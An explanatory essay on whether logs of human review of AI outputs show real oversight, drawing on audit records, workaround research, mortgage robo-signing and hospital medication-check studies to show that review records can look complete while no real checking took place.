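# Whether recorded human review of AI outputs shows real oversight

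## What a record of human review shows and leaves out

Human review, often called "human in the loop", is one of the most common safeguards on the use of artificial intelligence. A program drafts a medical note, flags a photograph, scores a loan application or writes code, and a person has to approve the result before it takes effect. Organisations that rely on human review usually keep a review record, which is a log entry, signature or click indicating that a named person reviewed a given output. Managers, auditors and courts may later treat that record as evidence that somebody was really overseeing the software. Its value as evidence ranges from good to very poor, depending on what it is used to show.

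### From output to log entry

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, publishes the format of one such record in *Amazon A2I Output Data*. A2I (Augmented AI) is a service that sends doubtful AI outputs to human reviewers. AWS has closed it to new customers, but the format is still a clear example.

In one AWS sample, image-recognition software labels a picture "Suggestive" with 96.7% confidence. The customer's rule sends any picture with that label to a person when the confidence is below 98%, so the service creates a review task. A reviewer accepts the task, looks at the picture, picks the labels that apply and submits them. The service then writes a file containing the original request, the software's full response, the rule that triggered the review, an identifier for the reviewer, the labels the reviewer chose and the submission time. The file may also record when the reviewer accepted the task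 and how many seconds they were active. In another AWS sample, a reviewer accepted a task at 18:59:15 and submitted it at 18:59:58, and the service counted 40.5 seconds of work.

This is more than many logs hold, but it has no field for what the reviewer examined. A reader of the file can't tell whether the reviewer spent those 40 seconds on the picture or on a message from a colleague. The software's stored response may include information that the service never showed the reviewer, so its presence in the file doesn't show that anyone saw it. For image moderation, the file keeps only positive answers, so if a reviewer studies the picture and selects "No content", the file doesn't record that answer.

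Two legal rules on record-keeping require the reviewer to be identified but don't require an account of how that person did the checking. In the United States, *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* in the online federal code (eCFR) requires signed electronic records for food and drugs to include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. For software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

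*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for running many AI agents (programs that plan and act with some independence). Its record of human review would include the approver's authority, the information presented and any modifications, as well as the usual name, time and decision. These additions would show an investigator whether the reviewer had the power to refuse and what was on the screen, but not whether the reviewer read it.

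Better security does not fill the gap either. Engineers can chain log entries together cryptographically so that any later alteration is visible. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) separates this integrity from what it calls answerability, because an intact log can still lack the information an overseer needs. The paper predicts that adding more entries of the same type will bring diminishing returns. Nobody seems to have tested that prediction yet, but it fits the AWS file, where a thousand more timestamps would reveal no more about the reviewer's attention.

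### Four claims that one entry may have to carry

Someone who cites a review record as proof of oversight could mean any of the following:

- the person opened the output;
- the person examined it;
- the person could judge it independently of the AI;
- the person had the authority and the time to reject it.

A typical log entry is evidence that a reviewer opened the output, but readers have to infer whether the reviewer examined it, was able to judge it, and had the authority and time to reject it. In an invented example, an insurer uses a language model to summarise claimants' medical files, and a claims handler must approve each summary. She opens one at 14:02:10 and approves it at 14:02:16 without reading past the heading. She could not have checked it anyway, because the medical file is in a hospital system for which she has no login. Only her supervisor can reject a summary, and her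 daily quota leaves about twenty seconds for each. The summary places the claimant's operation on the wrong knee, but the log shows only her name, the time and the word "approved", all of which are accurate.

Her approval is a pro forma review, which is a review recorded as complete even though the reviewer did not examine the item. The term implies no particular motive. Quotas, badly designed screens and boredom can all lead to pro forma reviews.

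Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of examining it oneself, and it can affect even reviewers who are trying to do the job properly. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, about how they supervise AI agents that write code. One developer described having to trust the model about a programming library they had never worked with. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. This developer had "reviewed every line", and the lines "looked legit", but the developer admitted to being no judge of Go. The developer had opened and examined the code, but largely without independent judgement. A log of that review would look the same as a log of a Go expert's review,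 and might look better if the newcomer took longer.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines the capacity to intervene as being able to recognise that action is necessary and having enough control to carry it out. This excludes an expert who can only add a comment, and a manager who has a stop button but doesn't understand the subject. The paper warns of an illusion of human control where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

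Of the conditions that review depends on, time is the one organisations have the strongest incentive to cut, because they usually bought the AI to save it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that the problem is worse for general-purpose AI than for older, narrow tools. A narrow tool produces a score or classification on a well-defined task, and the officer decides whether it makes sense in the wider context. A general-purpose model does the analysis itself, so an officer who wants an independent view has to redo much of the work. The paper calls it incoherent to promise both the full time saving and the full benefit of human judgement.

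Careful review probably doesn't always use up the time AI saves, because checking an answer can be much faster than producing it. A reviewer with the source document at hand can spot a wrong date in seconds. But there is a real trade-off between saving time and reviewing carefully when the reviewer would have to read everything the model processed. An organisation that reports both large time savings and careful review of every output should be able to explain how it found time for the review.

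Financial auditors have faced a similar problem for years. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, addressed managers' reviews of company accounts in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013). The alert states that confirming somebody signed off a review gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. Auditors have to test how the review operates and whether it could catch a material error.

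### Two identical logs, 40 errors and 180

Whether review works depends partly on numbers, mainly two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers stop or correct. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject or change as if they were wrong. Neither rate means much alone. A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%, and so does nothing to separate wrong outputs from correct ones.

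Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. Human reviewers approve or reject each one, and the log marks all 10,000 as reviewed. Suppose also, for now, that reviewers never reject a correct output.

| | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs marked as reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 160 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 40 | 180 |
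| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Review coverage is 100% in both columns. In the right-hand column, review barely lowered the error rate, from 2% of all outputs to 1.8% of approved outputs.

Naito (2026) gives the general formula in *Flow-by-Flow*. With V outputs, an error probability p and a catch rate d, the number of undetected errors is V × p × (1 − d), while the institution sees only the V × p × d that its reviewers found. Weaker review therefore makes the AI look better, which makes it easier to argue for less review. A manager in the left-hand column sees 160 errors and might put the AI's error rate at 1.6%, while a manager in the right-hand column sees 20 and might put it at 0.2%. The audit regulator warns against the same inference in its alert, which says that an auditor cannot conclude that a control is effective merely because no misstatements turned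 up.

The number of rejections in a log also doesn't show how well reviewers catch errors, because some rejections may be false alarms. Suppose the weaker reviewers catch their 20 errors but also wrongly reject 140 of the 9,800 correct outputs, a false alarm rate of about 1.4%. Their log then contains 160 rejections, the same number as the stronger reviewers' log. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the related point that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean desirable oversight, and recommends combining such figures with a close look at individual cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows one way to do this, in an experiment where language models served as the overseers. The researchers recorded whether an overseer that rejected a wrong recommendation named the violated criterion, because an overseer that tends to reject recommendations will reject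 some wrong ones by chance.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, a 2026 study of face recognition, found that untrained reviewers caught about 80% of the software's false positives (matches between two different people) in one configuration. But the catch rate fell by more than half at the strictest matching threshold compared with lower ones. Stricter thresholds let through fewer false matches, and those that remained were harder for people to detect. The catch rate also varied between algorithms with similar error rates. An organisation therefore can't assume that a catch rate measured in someone else's deployment, or in its own before the last software update, applies to its current system.

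The share of errors caught also depends on how much the reviewer checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, which let researchers set exactly how much checking it did. Each defective draft contained one wrong figure. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and 100% with nine. In another of the paper's experiments, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 cases where it had looked up a line that exposed it, so its misses came from not looking. People may well behave differently, and may miss an error even when they look at it. Still, a log with a single "reviewed" status would not have distinguished the review with no look-ups from the one with nine.

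Naito also offers a simple test of whether the effort was possible, which is to multiply the number of outputs by the time one proper review takes and compare the result with the reviewers' available hours. If each of the 10,000 outputs needs three minutes, the total is 500 hours. A team with 100 hours can review a fifth of them properly, or give each one 36 seconds. Naito calls this capacity constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it doesn't yield a catch rate. But the paper cites evidence from patent offices. When examiners were promoted and given less time per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

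### What the 2026 papers call it

Several papers from 2026 name this gap, but their terms refer to different failures. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look supervised although the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives needed to judge independently. The claims handler's case fits that definition however she uses her six seconds.

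*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. The distinction concerns what reviewers do, so a well-qualified reviewer with plenty of time who clicks "approve" without questioning the output is still carrying out ceremonial review. An organisation could therefore hire experts and give them real powers, and its reviews could still be ceremonial.

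In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare "human in the loop" to greenwashing because writers use the phrase to suggest safety without examining what the human does.

These papers are conceptual and do not measure how well oversight works. Kasneci and Kasneci call theirs a perspective piece and say they do not estimate how common the problem is. Chaturvedi and colleagues synthesise other people's work, and report that independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have mostly been done under simulated conditions. The arguments are persuasive about what can go wrong, but an organisation cannot use them to work out whether its own reviewers are closer to 80% or to 10%. Dhanorkar and colleagues did ask reviewers how they work, but did not count the errors that got through.

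## Why staff work around software

Office staff were working around awkward steps in software long before anyone had to approve AI outputs. Researchers define a workaround as a goal-driven departure from the prescribed way of working, made to get past an obstacle in the process or the software. Their studies help explain why people carry out reviews only as a formality, and why the log often looks normal afterwards.

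### From obstacle to workaround

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) draws on nearly 300 articles about offices, hospitals, factories and call centres to describe the steps by which a person arrives at a workaround. A clerk might go through these steps in an accounts office where software reads the amounts off supplier invoices. The clerk has to compare each amount with a scan of the invoice and tick "checked" before the company pays.

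The clerk has some goals from the company, such as paying suppliers the right amount by Friday, and some of his own, such as leaving at five. He then meets an obstacle, because each scan takes a minute to load and 300 invoices are waiting. In Alter's theory, the goals and the obstacle together create a perceived need for a workaround. The need only has to be perceived, so people also work around obstacles that don't exist.

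Next the clerk considers his options, which depend on what he knows. If he has noticed that the tick box works even when the scan hasn't loaded, he can tick without looking. He might also ask a temp to help, or check the paper originals in the post room. He weighs the time each option would save against the trouble it could cause and the chance that the company's monitoring would reveal it. His choice also depends on whether the option seems right to him and what his colleagues think of it.

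Monitoring can therefore change which workaround people choose without making them do the work. If the payment software refuses any invoice without a tick, the clerk has to tick the box but can do so without looking at the invoice as easily as before. Similarly, when a review step is compulsory and logged, people who would have skipped it may instead record a review without checking the output. Alter doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the theory.

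Alter separates the local effects of the clerk's action, such as a cleared queue, from its effects on other people's work. An auditor may later treat the ticks as evidence, and an analyst may use them to estimate how accurately the software reads invoices, though neither saw the clerk make his choice. If the workaround succeeds, he will probably repeat it, and Alter describes how an improvisation that took seconds can become routine within weeks.

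The theory is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it. Alter revised the model until it fitted the collected examples, so the fit is not independent support. The search found no accounts of people who considered a workaround and decided against it, and testing the weighing step would require such accounts. The sequence also assumes that workers are fairly rational. Alter excludes departures caused by inattention, so a bored clerk who stops looking at the scans without deciding to is not using a workaround. The clerk's reviews are still pro forma, and the log entries look the same as those of a colleague who stopped deliberately.

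### A narrower definition

Alter's definition is broad enough to include fraud. *Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) reviews 84 papers and defines a workaround more narrowly, as an alternative path to the same goal that someone takes when the designed path is blocked and that doesn't fully remove the block.

Most of the exclusions follow from the words "same goal". Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk rule out an employee who deliberately brought in computer viruses from home, because no official procedure leads to sabotage. They also rule out hospital staff who looked up a congresswoman's medical records out of curiosity, and doctors who chose diagnosis codes that paid better. Mistakes don't count under either definition, because they are unintentional.

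The narrower definition better separates a nurse who shares a password to treat a patient from one who shares it to snoop. It is harder to apply to a pro forma review, because the answer depends on how one describes the goal. The clerk who ticks without looking has found another path to the goal if it is to get suppliers paid, but not if it is to catch wrong amounts. Ejnefjäll, Ågerfalk and Hedrén (2023), in *Workarounds in Information Systems Research*, added 31 newer papers to the review and found that researchers were still using "workaround" to mean different things.

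### What each form leaves in the log

For someone reading a review record, the form of a workaround matters more than the reason for it. Any of these four could occur in the accounts office.

| Form | What the clerk does | What the review log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the step | Pays an urgent invoice through the bank's website and never opens the review screen | Nothing. The gap appears only if someone compares the log with the bank statement |
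| Completing it pro forma | Ticks "checked" without opening the scan | A complete entry with the right name, possibly after a very short time |
| Having someone or something else do it | Lets a temp use his login, or runs a small script that ticks the boxes | A complete entry with the clerk's name and no trace of the temp or the script |
| Redoing the work outside the system | Checks paper invoices against a spreadsheet all week and enters the ticks on Friday afternoon | Complete entries with the right name and the wrong times, a few seconds apart |

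Of these workarounds, only skipping a step leaves an obvious gap in the record. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk make a similar point about their own categories: bypassing a system leaves information missing from it, but using another system alongside it does not.

The cases in the second and fourth rows make it hard to identify poor review by looking for fast approvals. The careful clerk who enters a week's work on Friday can produce the same burst of ticks as one who checked nothing. The third row is also ambiguous, because the temp may have checked every invoice more thoroughly than the clerk would have.

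Alter's collection has real examples of most of these. Staff in several workplaces logged on once and let colleagues use the same session, so the system recorded the wrong person. Call-centre workers selling insurance typed dummy data into compulsory fields because the software wouldn't give a quote without it. On a mandatory training course, employees pressed the return key repeatedly until the course ended. In one children's services agency, social workers under pressure to meet targets marked cases as completed while holding them back for further review, so their false records hid extra work.

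### Twenty-nine workarounds in a supermarket chain

Much of the research on workarounds comes from hospitals, where a departure from procedure can injure someone. *Workarounds in Retail Work Systems* (Van de Weerd, Vollers and colleagues, 2019) looked at a lower-stakes workplace, a large Dutch supermarket chain that had introduced a new online platform for staff in 2016. One of the researchers interviewed and observed 12 team managers in four stores around Amsterdam. The researchers compared what the managers did with the company's written procedures and found 29 workarounds.

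The team posted a survey in a Facebook group for the chain's team managers to check whether the 29 workarounds were used beyond the four stores. The 292 respondents marked the ones they used on a list, and all 29 were in use at other stores. The most common was continuing to use the old platform, which 247 respondents (85%) reported. The survey is good evidence that the workarounds existed across the chain. It is weaker evidence of how common they were, because the respondents volunteered, and it doesn't show how often anyone used them.

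Staff can do required work without it appearing in the official log, as happened with the shift report. Managers had to write one after every shift in a dedicated application, and read the previous one before starting. Many wrote it elsewhere. In the survey, 72 respondents used Google Drive, 73 shared reports by text message, 34 used Word and 25 used a notebook. Managers who preferred Google Drive said that everyone could edit the document and that the official application made them fill in unnecessary fields. Someone at head office who checked only the official application could have concluded that these stores had stopped writing reports, when their managers were still writing them and commenting on each other's.

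The second most common workaround, reported by 236 respondents, had a different cause. Managers looked up product numbers in a separate app before placing an order. The ordering app could already find the numbers, but its manual didn't explain how. Alter's theory covers cases like this because it includes obstacles that people perceive, even if the software doesn't impose them.

The researchers classified 69% of the workarounds as routine, avoidable and deliberate. They contrast this with an earlier health-care study in which most workarounds were unplanned, and suggest that lower stakes may explain the difference. *Why Work Around the Process?* (2023), a field study in six organisations by Soffer, Outmazgin and colleagues, also treats workarounds as decisions. It traces them to employees' perception that the process they have to follow doesn't fit their own goals, their unit's or the organisation's.

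### Signing without reading

Workarounds in the supermarket usually caused, at worst, some lost time or a report in the wrong place. American mortgage companies used one of the same workarounds, pro forma completion, on sworn evidence.

After the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage companies were repossessing enormous numbers of homes. In about half of US states they had to go through a court, and judges often decided cases on paper, relying on an affidavit (a sworn written statement) about the loan and the debt. The person signing typically swore to personal knowledge of the facts. "Robo-signing" meant signing these documents without checking them.

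The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) describes how one bank signed foreclosure documents. HUD, the federal housing department, insured many of the loans. The bank's incomplete records listed 809,000 documents signed in two years, and the ten busiest signers had each signed between 31,000 and 78,000. Many signers said they checked only that the document named them as the signer. One described signing stacks 12 to 18 inches high, and others admitted signing during unrelated meetings.

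Nearly every element of Alter's theory appears in the inspectors' account. The obstacle was the volume of documents, which rose from 4,000 in November 2009 to more than 64,000 the following April. The bank assessed employees partly on how many documents they processed. Monitoring did not deter workarounds because quality-control staff, by their own testimony, concentrated on whether the name stamps were straight and legible. Many signers also believed the checking had happened elsewhere. They said they relied on "a system" to ensure the documents were accurate, but none could effectively describe it. A vice president had told one manager that the information was already verified and that she only had to find the "Sign Here" sticker.

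Other mortgage companies had problems similar to Bank of America's. For the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), three federal banking regulators (the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS) examined 14 mortgage companies and about 2,800 borrowers' files. They found that signers often hadn't checked the documents, and that most of the companies had too few staff or had only recently hired inexperienced ones. Yet the borrowers in these files were far behind on their payments. Where the amount in an affidavit differed from the company's records, the difference was typically under $500, and it went against the borrower nearly half the time.

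Those findings don't establish that the missing review did little harm, though they could suggest it. The regulators found some foreclosures that should have stopped, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a trial repayment plan. They said their sample was too small to reliably estimate how many there were. They also didn't analyse each loan's full payment history, so they could have missed borrowers who fell behind only because the company had misapplied their payments. Even if most affidavits were right, that was because most borrowers in foreclosure owed the money, and it doesn't show whether the signers would have caught the exceptions.

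The courts saw the signing of unread affidavits as an offence against themselves. Levy (2011), dissenting in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*, a decision of Maine's highest court, recounts the testimony of an employee of the loan company GMAC who signed about 8,000 documents a month. If he did nothing else for 21 eight-hour days a month, he had about 75 seconds per document. He admitted that he didn't read the affidavits, although he did look at the calculation of the amount owed. The majority called the affidavit fraudulent and the practice reprehensible, but upheld a lower court's decision to do no more than award the homeowner $23,779 in legal costs. Levy wanted a hearing on contempt of court, partly because a false affidavit is so hard to recognise. A careless signer can easily produce one that looks trustworthy, and the judge has no live witness to question.

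According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years*, employees of the firm DocX forged the signatures of authorised staff. Some of its temporary workers signed thousands of documents a day. The executive, who took part in a scheme that produced more than a million falsely signed documents, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud.

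DocX is easy to classify, but the unread affidavits are harder. Alter's definition of a workaround covers them, though it expressly leaves open where a workaround ends and deception begins. Under Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk's definition, the answer depends on whose goal is considered. The mortgage company's goal was a court order, and an unread affidavit was another way to get one, but the court's goal was to hear from somebody who knew the facts, which an unread affidavit couldn't achieve.

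It seems more useful to ask what the signer of a record is claiming. An affidavit that claims personal knowledge is false if the signer has none. This holds even if the figures are correct and the signer believes them, as may have been the case for the manager who looked for the sticker. She could have signed just as quickly and told the truth if the document had said only that a colleague had told her the figures were verified, but it would have been much less useful to the court.

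Review records for AI outputs also vary in how explicit they are. Clicking "Approve" records little about what the reviewer did, but a reviewer who clicks "I have compared this summary with the medical file" without opening the file has made a false statement, though usually not a sworn one. More explicit wording makes clear what the reviewer is vouching for and may make some people hesitate, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the file. Employees signed thousands of the mortgage affidavits without checking the facts in them, even though the affidavits were about as explicit as a record can be.

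### Rule-breaking or a sign of bad design

Managers and researchers disagree about whether to eliminate workarounds or learn from them. The main argument for eliminating them is that they can have effects the worker can't see. In one of Alter's examples, staff at an AT&T switching station had disabled warning alarms because of false alarms. A manageable power problem then grew until it grounded flights for 85,000 passengers. A workaround can also hide the fault that caused it, because the work keeps getting done and nobody reports a problem.

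Some obstacles are deliberate. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk point out that hospital systems for giving out medicines often slow nurses down, and that hospitals accept this because the extra steps can prevent errors. Human review of AI outputs is also meant to hold an output back until somebody has looked at it, so the delay it causes is weak evidence of bad design.

One argument for allowing workarounds is that the people doing the work often know something the designers didn't. Alter cites engineers who had learned that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluid unless they entered the pipes as cold. Tighter control can also backfire. When one organisation's quality-control group insisted on detailed project plans, some employees filled in the forms with invalid data to buy time, and the researcher who studied them concluded that stricter enforcement might produce more false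 data.

The supermarket managers said the company should prevent only one of the 29 workarounds, the needless search for product numbers. They said it should adopt 7, redesign the process behind 11 and ignore 10. But the managers used the workarounds themselves, and van de Weerd and colleagues acknowledge that senior managers or the software's developers might have judged the workarounds differently.

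In *Digital workarounds*, van Offenbeek takes the middle position that a workaround is acceptable if it lets people do their jobs and respects the organisation's policies, even if it departs from what the software expects. The shift report in Google Drive would pass that test as long as the next manager could read it. The clerk who checks paper invoices and enters the ticks on Friday would also pass, although an auditor would want to know that the recorded times were wrong. The clerk who never looks would fail, because nobody has done the check, in the software or outside it.

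An organisation can still learn from the clerk who never looks at the scans, but adopting his method would mean abolishing the review. Soffer and colleagues warn that organisations shouldn't automatically adopt even harmless workarounds, and recommend finding the problem behind them and looking for other solutions. In the accounts office, the problem is that scans take a minute to load. If the company disciplines the clerk but doesn't fix the slow scans, he still has 300 invoices to clear by Friday and a reason to look for a workaround that is harder to detect.

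The research can't yet show which side is right more often. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk found in their review that three papers had established negative consequences of workarounds and three had established positive ones, with one paper in both groups. They called for studies that measure both the good and bad effects of the same workaround.

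## Hospital scans, double-checks and alerts compared with what observers saw

Hospitals log many safety checks, and researchers have spent hundreds of hours on wards watching staff carry them out. Readers can therefore compare the record of a check with what an observer saw. Staff are usually checking a drug dose rather than an AI output, but the log entry has the same basic contents as a record of AI review: a name, a time and a confirmation.

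### What the nurse scans

Hospitals introduced bar-code medication administration to catch nurses' errors in selecting a drug or identifying a patient. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes the intended sequence. The nurse scans a staff badge to log in, collects the drugs, and compares their labels by eye with the patient's electronic medication record. The nurse then scans the bar codes on each drug and on the patient's wristband, gives the drug and documents it.

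The software compares the scans with the prescription to confirm the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. If something doesn't match, an alert sounds or appears on the screen. The nurse can correct the problem, for example by fetching a different tablet, or can override the alert and enter a reason. Nurses also use an override to continue when a bar code won't scan. A central database stores every alert, override and administration.

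A scan record is stronger evidence than a log entry containing only "approved", because the nurse had to do something physical to produce it. But the database doesn't record where the bar codes were. Two matching scans show that the right patient received the right drug only if one code was on that patient's wrist and the other was on the packet the nurse opened.

### Overrides in the log, bar codes on the door frame

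Koppel and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses in two, interviewed staff and managers, attended meetings about the system, took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of override logs from four hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause for them.

The logs covered 307,698 drug administrations, and nurses overrode the drug scan in 31,772 of them, or 10.3%. They overrode the patient scan on 4.2% of the 142,203 occasions when a nurse gave a patient one or more drugs. This figure appears in the paper's abstract as 4.2% "of patients charted", but it isn't the share of patients affected, because a patient who stayed for a week would be counted many times.

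An override is a workaround that the system records, and the reasons nurses entered could be useful. They attributed 1,334 of the patient overrides to dead batteries, broken scanners and other equipment failures, and one hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines. Another 3,631 involved wristbands that were missing or unreadable, some because patients had chewed or soaked them. One cause was a sticker placed over the bar code to remind staff to scan it.

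But in about three-quarters of the drug overrides, nurses reported that the code wouldn't scan, but not whether the fault lay in the code, the scanner or something else. Koppel and colleagues also caution that the logged reasons are staff explanations, and that counting them doesn't measure how often each workaround happens.

Many of the other workarounds leave a normal entry. Nurses made spare copies of patients' wristband codes and attached them to door frames, carts, clipboards and the scanner, or wore several on a sleeve. If a nurse scans the copy on the door frame and then gives the drug to the wrong patient, the database still receives a valid patient code and a matching drug code, and no alert sounds.

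A nurse with four tablets to give could scan one packet four times, and the software then couldn't warn that another packet contained a different strength. A nurse who gave 4 mg from a 10 mg syringe might leave the entry at 10 mg because correcting it took extra steps. Some staff recorded a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it, partly because the system prompted them to record this straight after the scan. Others muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients.

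An auditor who searched the logs for overrides would find the nurse who reported a missing wristband, but not the one who scanned a copy of the wristband code on the door frame. Setting a target for fewer overrides could also be risky, because nurses can meet it by scanning spare copies. Koppel and colleagues don't report nurses doing this to meet a target, but the copies they saw show that it would be easy.

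The scanners did catch mistakes. In the year from June 2006, nurses at the four hospitals apparently changed course after 23,828 logged mismatch alerts, or nearly four for every 1,000 times a nurse gave a drug or identified a patient. The study didn't measure errors or harm, so it can't show which workarounds were dangerous.

### Errors in 5,793 observed doses

*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018), a Dutch study by van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, did count errors. Observers accompanied nurses in hospitals that used bar-code scanning and recorded 5,793 medication administrations to 1,230 patients. The observers were pharmacy students who had passed an examination in the observation technique. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what was being recorded.

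After statistical adjustment, the odds of at least one medication error were 3.06 times as high when a workaround occurred as when none did (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). Odds differ from error rates, so errors were not necessarily three times as common. If, for illustration, 20% of doses without a workaround had an error, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 3.06 gives odds of 0.765, or an error rate of 43%, a little over twice as high.

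The team has published two figures for how often workarounds happened. The 2018 abstract gives 66% of administrations. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) gives 62.7%, or 3,633 of the same 5,793 doses. Rounding can't explain the gap, since 66% would be about 3,820 doses. Missing information about three nurses can't explain it either, because leaving out their doses only raises the later figure to 62.8%. The two analyses may have counted workarounds slightly differently, but this is a guess, and 62.7% is the safer figure to quote.

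Nurses skipped scanning altogether for about 23% of all the doses observed. The 2018 abstract's figure of 36% for "not scanning at all" is easy to misread as a share of all doses, but the counts in the 2020 paper show that it is a share of the doses with a workaround (1,307 of 3,633).

An association this strong is a good reason to worry about workarounds, but it doesn't prove that they cause errors, because understaffing could cause both. In the 2020 analysis, the odds of a workaround were 5.61 times as high on wards with at least six patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer. A nurse with that many patients may also make more mistakes for reasons unrelated to scanning, and statistical adjustment can only account for differences that researchers measure.

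The types of error also make it harder to attribute the difference to irregular scanning. Omitted doses made up 78% of errors, drugs that nobody had ordered 8%, and wrong doses 6%. Skipping a scan could let a wrong tablet through, but it is less clear how it would make a nurse forget a tablet. A missing drug could lead to both an omitted dose and an irregular scan. Losing the software's check probably accounts for some of the threefold difference, but these data don't show how much.

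The Dutch 62.7% and the American 10.3% come from different hospitals, software, decades and definitions, so the gap between them doesn't show that logs miss five-sixths of workarounds. Estimating that share would require both a log and an observer for the same doses.

### Two signatures and one calculation

Koppel and colleagues list a workaround in which a second nurse confirms a high-risk drug without looking at it. Many hospitals require these double-checks, particularly for children, whose doses often depend on their weight. How much the second check helps depends largely on what the second nurse is told before checking.

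In an independent check, the second nurse works from the prescription and the drug without being given the first nurse's answer, while in a primed check the first nurse shares it. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024), a nurse on an English children's ward describes a primed check. A colleague holds up a bottle, says it is paracetamol and that they want 3 ml, and the other person says yes or no. If the correct amount was 2 ml, the second nurse may confirm that the syringe holds 3 ml without working out the dose, and both nurses then sign.

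*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of nurses double-checking medication. One of them, in a Sydney children's hospital in 2016, is unusually informative because the researchers recorded whether each check was independent and looked for errors separately. Seven trained observers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers noted the drug, the amount and the type of check, but had no access to the patients' medication charts. Later, a reviewer who didn't know which doses nurses had double-checked compared the observations with the charts.

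The hospital's written policy required an independent double-check for most drugs but made it optional for lower-risk ones, such as many creams and vitamins. The policy barred nurses from sharing details before the check and included a flow chart of who should do what.

| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a completed double-check | 3,332 (93.5%) | 416 (26.4%) |
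| Doses with an independent double-check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Errors per 100 doses, with double-check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without a completed double-check | 71 | 37 |
| Adjusted odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

Compliance with the mandatory check was 93.5% if any completed check counts, but 1.0% under the hospital's own definition. An audit that counted second signatures would probably have found a rate near the higher figure. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each of the 803 checks that observers timed, so a search for suspiciously fast checks would have missed most of the problem.

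The error rates look alarming partly because the definition of an error was broad. It included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors, and one dose could have several errors.

When policy required a double-check, the researchers found no measurable benefit from completing it, in either the number of errors or their potential severity. The odds ratio was 0.89, close to the value of 1 that would mean no difference, but the interval is wide. The true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The comparison group was small, with only 231 doses that lacked a completed double-check.

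The result is mainly about primed checks. There were so few independent checks that the researchers had to combine them with the primed ones, and they say they could not tell whether independent checking works. The study therefore does not prove that having a second person check is useless.

Nurses did make fewer errors when they asked for an optional double-check. The researchers suggest that nurses asked when they were unsure, and those with less than two years' experience asked more often. If so, a voluntary check would be more useful than a routine one. But the checks were not assigned at random, and the nurses who asked may have been more careful anyway.

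The researchers estimated that the checking nurses spent 133 hours a day on mandatory double-checks across the hospital, at a cost of about A$2.7 million a year, excluding time spent looking for a colleague. Being observed probably made nurses more careful than usual, so checking may have been worse on an ordinary day.

Sutherland and colleagues found much the same pattern during 230 hours of observation on three children's wards in England. Two registered nurses had to sign for most drugs, and primed checks had become a way to meet that requirement. The researchers call the process "performative at best". Nurses were short of time and colleagues, and some thought a fresh check was pointless for a familiar patient. One nurse, who had given a child the same dose over three shifts, saw no reason to repeat the whole process because the dose had been right on Wednesday.

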